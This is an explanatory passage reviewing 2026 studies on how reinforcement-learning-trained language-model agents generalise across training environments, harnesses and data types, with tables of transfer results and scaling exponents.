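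If further training is allowed, training the agent in the new environment works much better than relying on transfer. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. In 14 of them, its score in the second environment was at most 3 points below the score from training there alone. The other six included ALFWorld followed by BabyAI, where the model scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 after training only there. Across all pairs, the score in the first environment fell by only 2.0 points on average. Training on all five environments in sequence gave results similar to training on a mixture of them.

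### Which training environments did the least harm

The small average gains in that study do not occur everywhere. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle on a grid) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so training elsewhere could hardly have lowered its scores there. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. One was briefly trained with reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other had a supervised warm-up, in which it imitated expert demonstrations from SciWorld and its own earlier attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld.

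Success rates in unfamiliar environments fell in 16 of 18 cases. The table gives the results for the model that had the warm-up, with changes in percentage points.

| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per episode | Change there | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
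| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that training environments help to preserve performance elsewhere when they give the agent more information to read at each step and require more planning. They measure the amount of information by the length of the observations and the amount of planning by the length of an episode, counting every failure as 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both, while WebShop requires less planning and ALFWorld gives the agent less to read.

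The realism of the training environment did not predict how well agents generalised. The success rate in SciWorld fell from 18.0% before training to 13.0% after training on Sokoban and 10.0% after training on ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld's household chores resemble SciWorld's laboratory tasks and Sokoban's puzzles do not. Liu and colleagues describe this as stronger generalisation from Sokoban, but both kinds of training lowered the success rate, and Sokoban only lowered it less.

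The amount learned could also explain the pattern, because training on ALFWorld produced both the largest gain in the training environment and the largest loss elsewhere. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained for longer on Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68 points. The extra training increased the average loss elsewhere to 4.7 points, but this was still less than the loss from ALFWorld, so the environment itself seems to matter. With only four environments, many other properties would fit the ranking equally well, and the researchers call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

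The two studies got opposite results even for the same pair of environments. Training on ALFWorld raised WebShop scores by about 6 points for both of Xi and colleagues' models, but lowered WebShop success rates by 19 and 8 points for Liu and colleagues' two starting models. The studies used different models and training settings. Liu and colleagues' models had also already been trained on WebShop, by practice or by imitating attempts at it, so they had more WebShop skill to lose.

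### Irrelevant details, warm-up and reasoning

To test the first property directly, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training episodes, such as a remark that the wall is blue. This is a form of domain randomisation that changes only what the agent observes. Performance in the training environment changed little. Elsewhere, the success rate rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, by an average of 2.8 percentage points over all 15. The largest rise was in WebShop after training on Sokoban, from 15.0% to 24.8%. (For the model without the warm-up, the published relative improvements of 33–43% are too high, since the success rates imply 20–30%.)

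One of their suggestions for irrelevant text is a monitor in an ALFWorld room that displays a random WebShop page. Training with such pages would expose the agent to part of the test environment, which could account for some of any improvement on WebShop.

The supervised warm-up limited the loss of performance in the environments it covered. After training on Sokoban, the WebShop success rate fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The warm-up did not include Sokoban. After training on WebShop, the Sokoban success rate fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with the warm-up, but rose from 12.5% to 12.8% without it. A warm-up is therefore risky if it leaves out environments that the agent will later face.

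Liu and colleagues also trained models to act immediately instead of writing out their reasoning first. Without reasoning, success in unfamiliar environments was lower in 13 of the 17 comparisons they report. After training on ALFWorld, for example, the warmed-up model succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time with reasoning and 1.0% without it. Testing only in the training environment would not have revealed this weakness, since in Sokoban the warmed-up model improved by 61 points without reasoning and only 36 with it.

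### A planning model that failed in new domains

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) reports a much starker result. The model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, reads a formal description of a planning problem and writes a complete plan without interacting with an environment. A program then checks the plan. The researchers generated 40,000 problems from ten domains, such as loading ferries and stacking blocks, and trained the model to imitate a conventional planner's plans. It wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains, but for none of 500 problems from two new domains.

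Another version switched to reinforcement learning after one round of imitation, with a reward based on the checker's verdict. It reached 78.1% in the familiar domains but still scored 0% in the new ones, so learning by imitation was not the only cause of the failure.

Despite the score of 0%, some ability carried over to the new domains. The plans mostly had correct syntax and rarely broke the rules about when an action is possible. They failed because they looped or wandered without reaching the goal. The results omit the original model's score in these domains, so it is unclear whether training damaged an existing ability or failed to create one. The second seems more likely, because the original model produced so few valid plans that reinforcement learning could not start from it.

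Belcamino and colleagues caution that they tested one small model in two new domains, and that more varied training might produce a more general ability to plan. Even a model that could solve some problems in half of all new domains would have a one in four chance of failing every problem in two randomly chosen domains.

The model also depended heavily on how a problem was written. Replacing all the meaningful names with arbitrary symbols, in both training and testing, lowered the average in the familiar domains to 71.4%, and one domain dropped from 98% to 0%. Removing time stamps and brackets from the plans lowered the average to 72.2%. Success at stacking blocks fell from 90% to 4% with this change, but reinforcement learning brought it back up to 92%.

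### The same task through a different interface

Such changes also occur in practice, because a language model acts through a "harness", the software that gives the model its instructions, names its tools, presents their results, controls how much history is kept and sets the working procedure. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each of these five components, which gives 243 possible harnesses. They trained on 18 of them, chosen so that every pair of versions from different components appeared together equally often. They tested on 18 others and on Claude Code, an existing harness from outside the set.

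The table shows the success rates of a model with 30 billion parameters on a benchmark of office-style computer tasks.

| Trained with | Basic harness | New combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic harness only | 59.8% | 48.1% | 46.0% |
| 18 varied harnesses | 59.6% | 58.6% | 49.6% |

Varied training reduced the drop between the basic harness and new combinations from 11.7 points to 1.0, with almost no loss on the basic harness. The drop between the basic harness and Claude Code shrank much less, from 13.8 points to 10.0. This matches Kirk and colleagues' ranking of tests, in which new combinations of familiar values are easier than entirely new values.

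Here the researchers could define the distance between two contexts as the number of components in which their harnesses differ. This measure is crude because renaming the tools counts as much as changing the whole working procedure. Training on more harnesses did not always help. For the same amount of training, a smaller model did worse when trained on all 243 harnesses than when trained on the selected 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses.

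### More worlds or more practice

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared different ways of adding training data, using models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They defined the loss as minus the logarithm of the success rate on held-out tasks, and fitted the formula

loss = K × D^(−α) + minimum loss,

where D is the amount of one kind of data and K is a constant. A larger exponent α means that extra data of that kind helps more. The last column of the table shows how much of the loss above the minimum disappears when D doubles.

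| What increases | Exponent α | Reduction from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Separate worlds, such as code repositories or apps | 0.44 | 26% |
| Different tools or rules within a world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Seeds or starting states only | 0.07 | 5% |

One experiment varied the number of repositories while keeping the number of programming environments at 64 and the amount of training constant. When all the environments were variations on one repository, the model solved 18.0% of tasks from unseen repositories, compared with 26.1% when there were eight variations on each of eight repositories.

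New worlds are also the most expensive kind of data. The researchers estimate that new worlds are the best value as long as each costs no more than about $40, and that a code repository with working tests probably costs more. They are confident in the order of the exponents but not in their exact values.

*EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns from adding training environments, because performance on unseen tool-use tasks rose more between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so we would expect a smaller gain from the second even without diminishing returns.

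The extra worlds do not have to be realistic. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching template-generated articles about fictional people. A typical question asks for the sister of a friend of someone's parent. The 7B model's score on HotpotQA, a set of real questions that require several searches, rose from 44.2 to 64.1 out of 100. This gain was much larger than most of the gains from transfer between Xi and colleagues' environments, probably because the agent used the same search and answer commands in training and on HotpotQA.

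Training on real questions about Wikipedia worked better than training on fictional ones when the tests were based on the same edition of Wikipedia. On tests based on newer editions, this advantage shrank, and for the Qwen models it disappeared. Some fictional questions helped, but those that described people by rare attributes taught agents to find the right article with a single search, so the agents stopped breaking questions down into steps and did worse on real ones.

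### How far the results apply to larger models

These controlled comparisons used models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models. He and colleagues leave tests of frontier models to future work. *State2State* (2026), which trains models to reach states they have found by exploring, reports promising transfer between environments but also tests only small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training across many domains at once, with gradually increasing noise in the environments, and reports much better performance in imperfect conditions. The report is evidence that developers use such methods in full-scale training, but it does not measure how a frontier model's generalisation gap changes with the number of training environments.

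Specific transfer results may not carry over even between small models. Xi and colleagues' 3B and 7B models had almost the same average gain in unfamiliar environments, but in 6 of the 20 pairs of environments, training helped one model and harmed the other. In *EnvScaler* (2026), which trained models in synthetic tool-use environments, smaller models tended to learn poorer strategies from reinforcement learning, and these did not generalise well to new environments. A 1.7B model's 0% score is therefore a poor guide to how a much larger model would perform.

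Broader patterns look more reliable. In all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task that He and colleagues tested, adding environments helped more than adding tasks, and adding tasks helped more than adding repeated attempts. Bai and colleagues found that varied harnesses helped both of their models, which had 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Varied worlds and interfaces will probably help larger models too, but not by the same amount, because a larger model may already handle most interfaces well and so have less to gain.

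Larger models also make the gap harder to measure, because their pre-training text is more likely to cover the test. WebShop and ALFWorld have been public for years, so a high score there may partly reflect familiarity. One way to check is to ask matching questions about the real world and a fictional copy of it, where remembered facts don't help. On one such test, Kabra and colleagues' original 7B model scored 23.6 on the real version and 15.6 on the fictional version. After training in fictional worlds, it scored 39.1 and 40.6, so its advantage on real facts had disappeared. Training on real questions preserved or widened that advantage.
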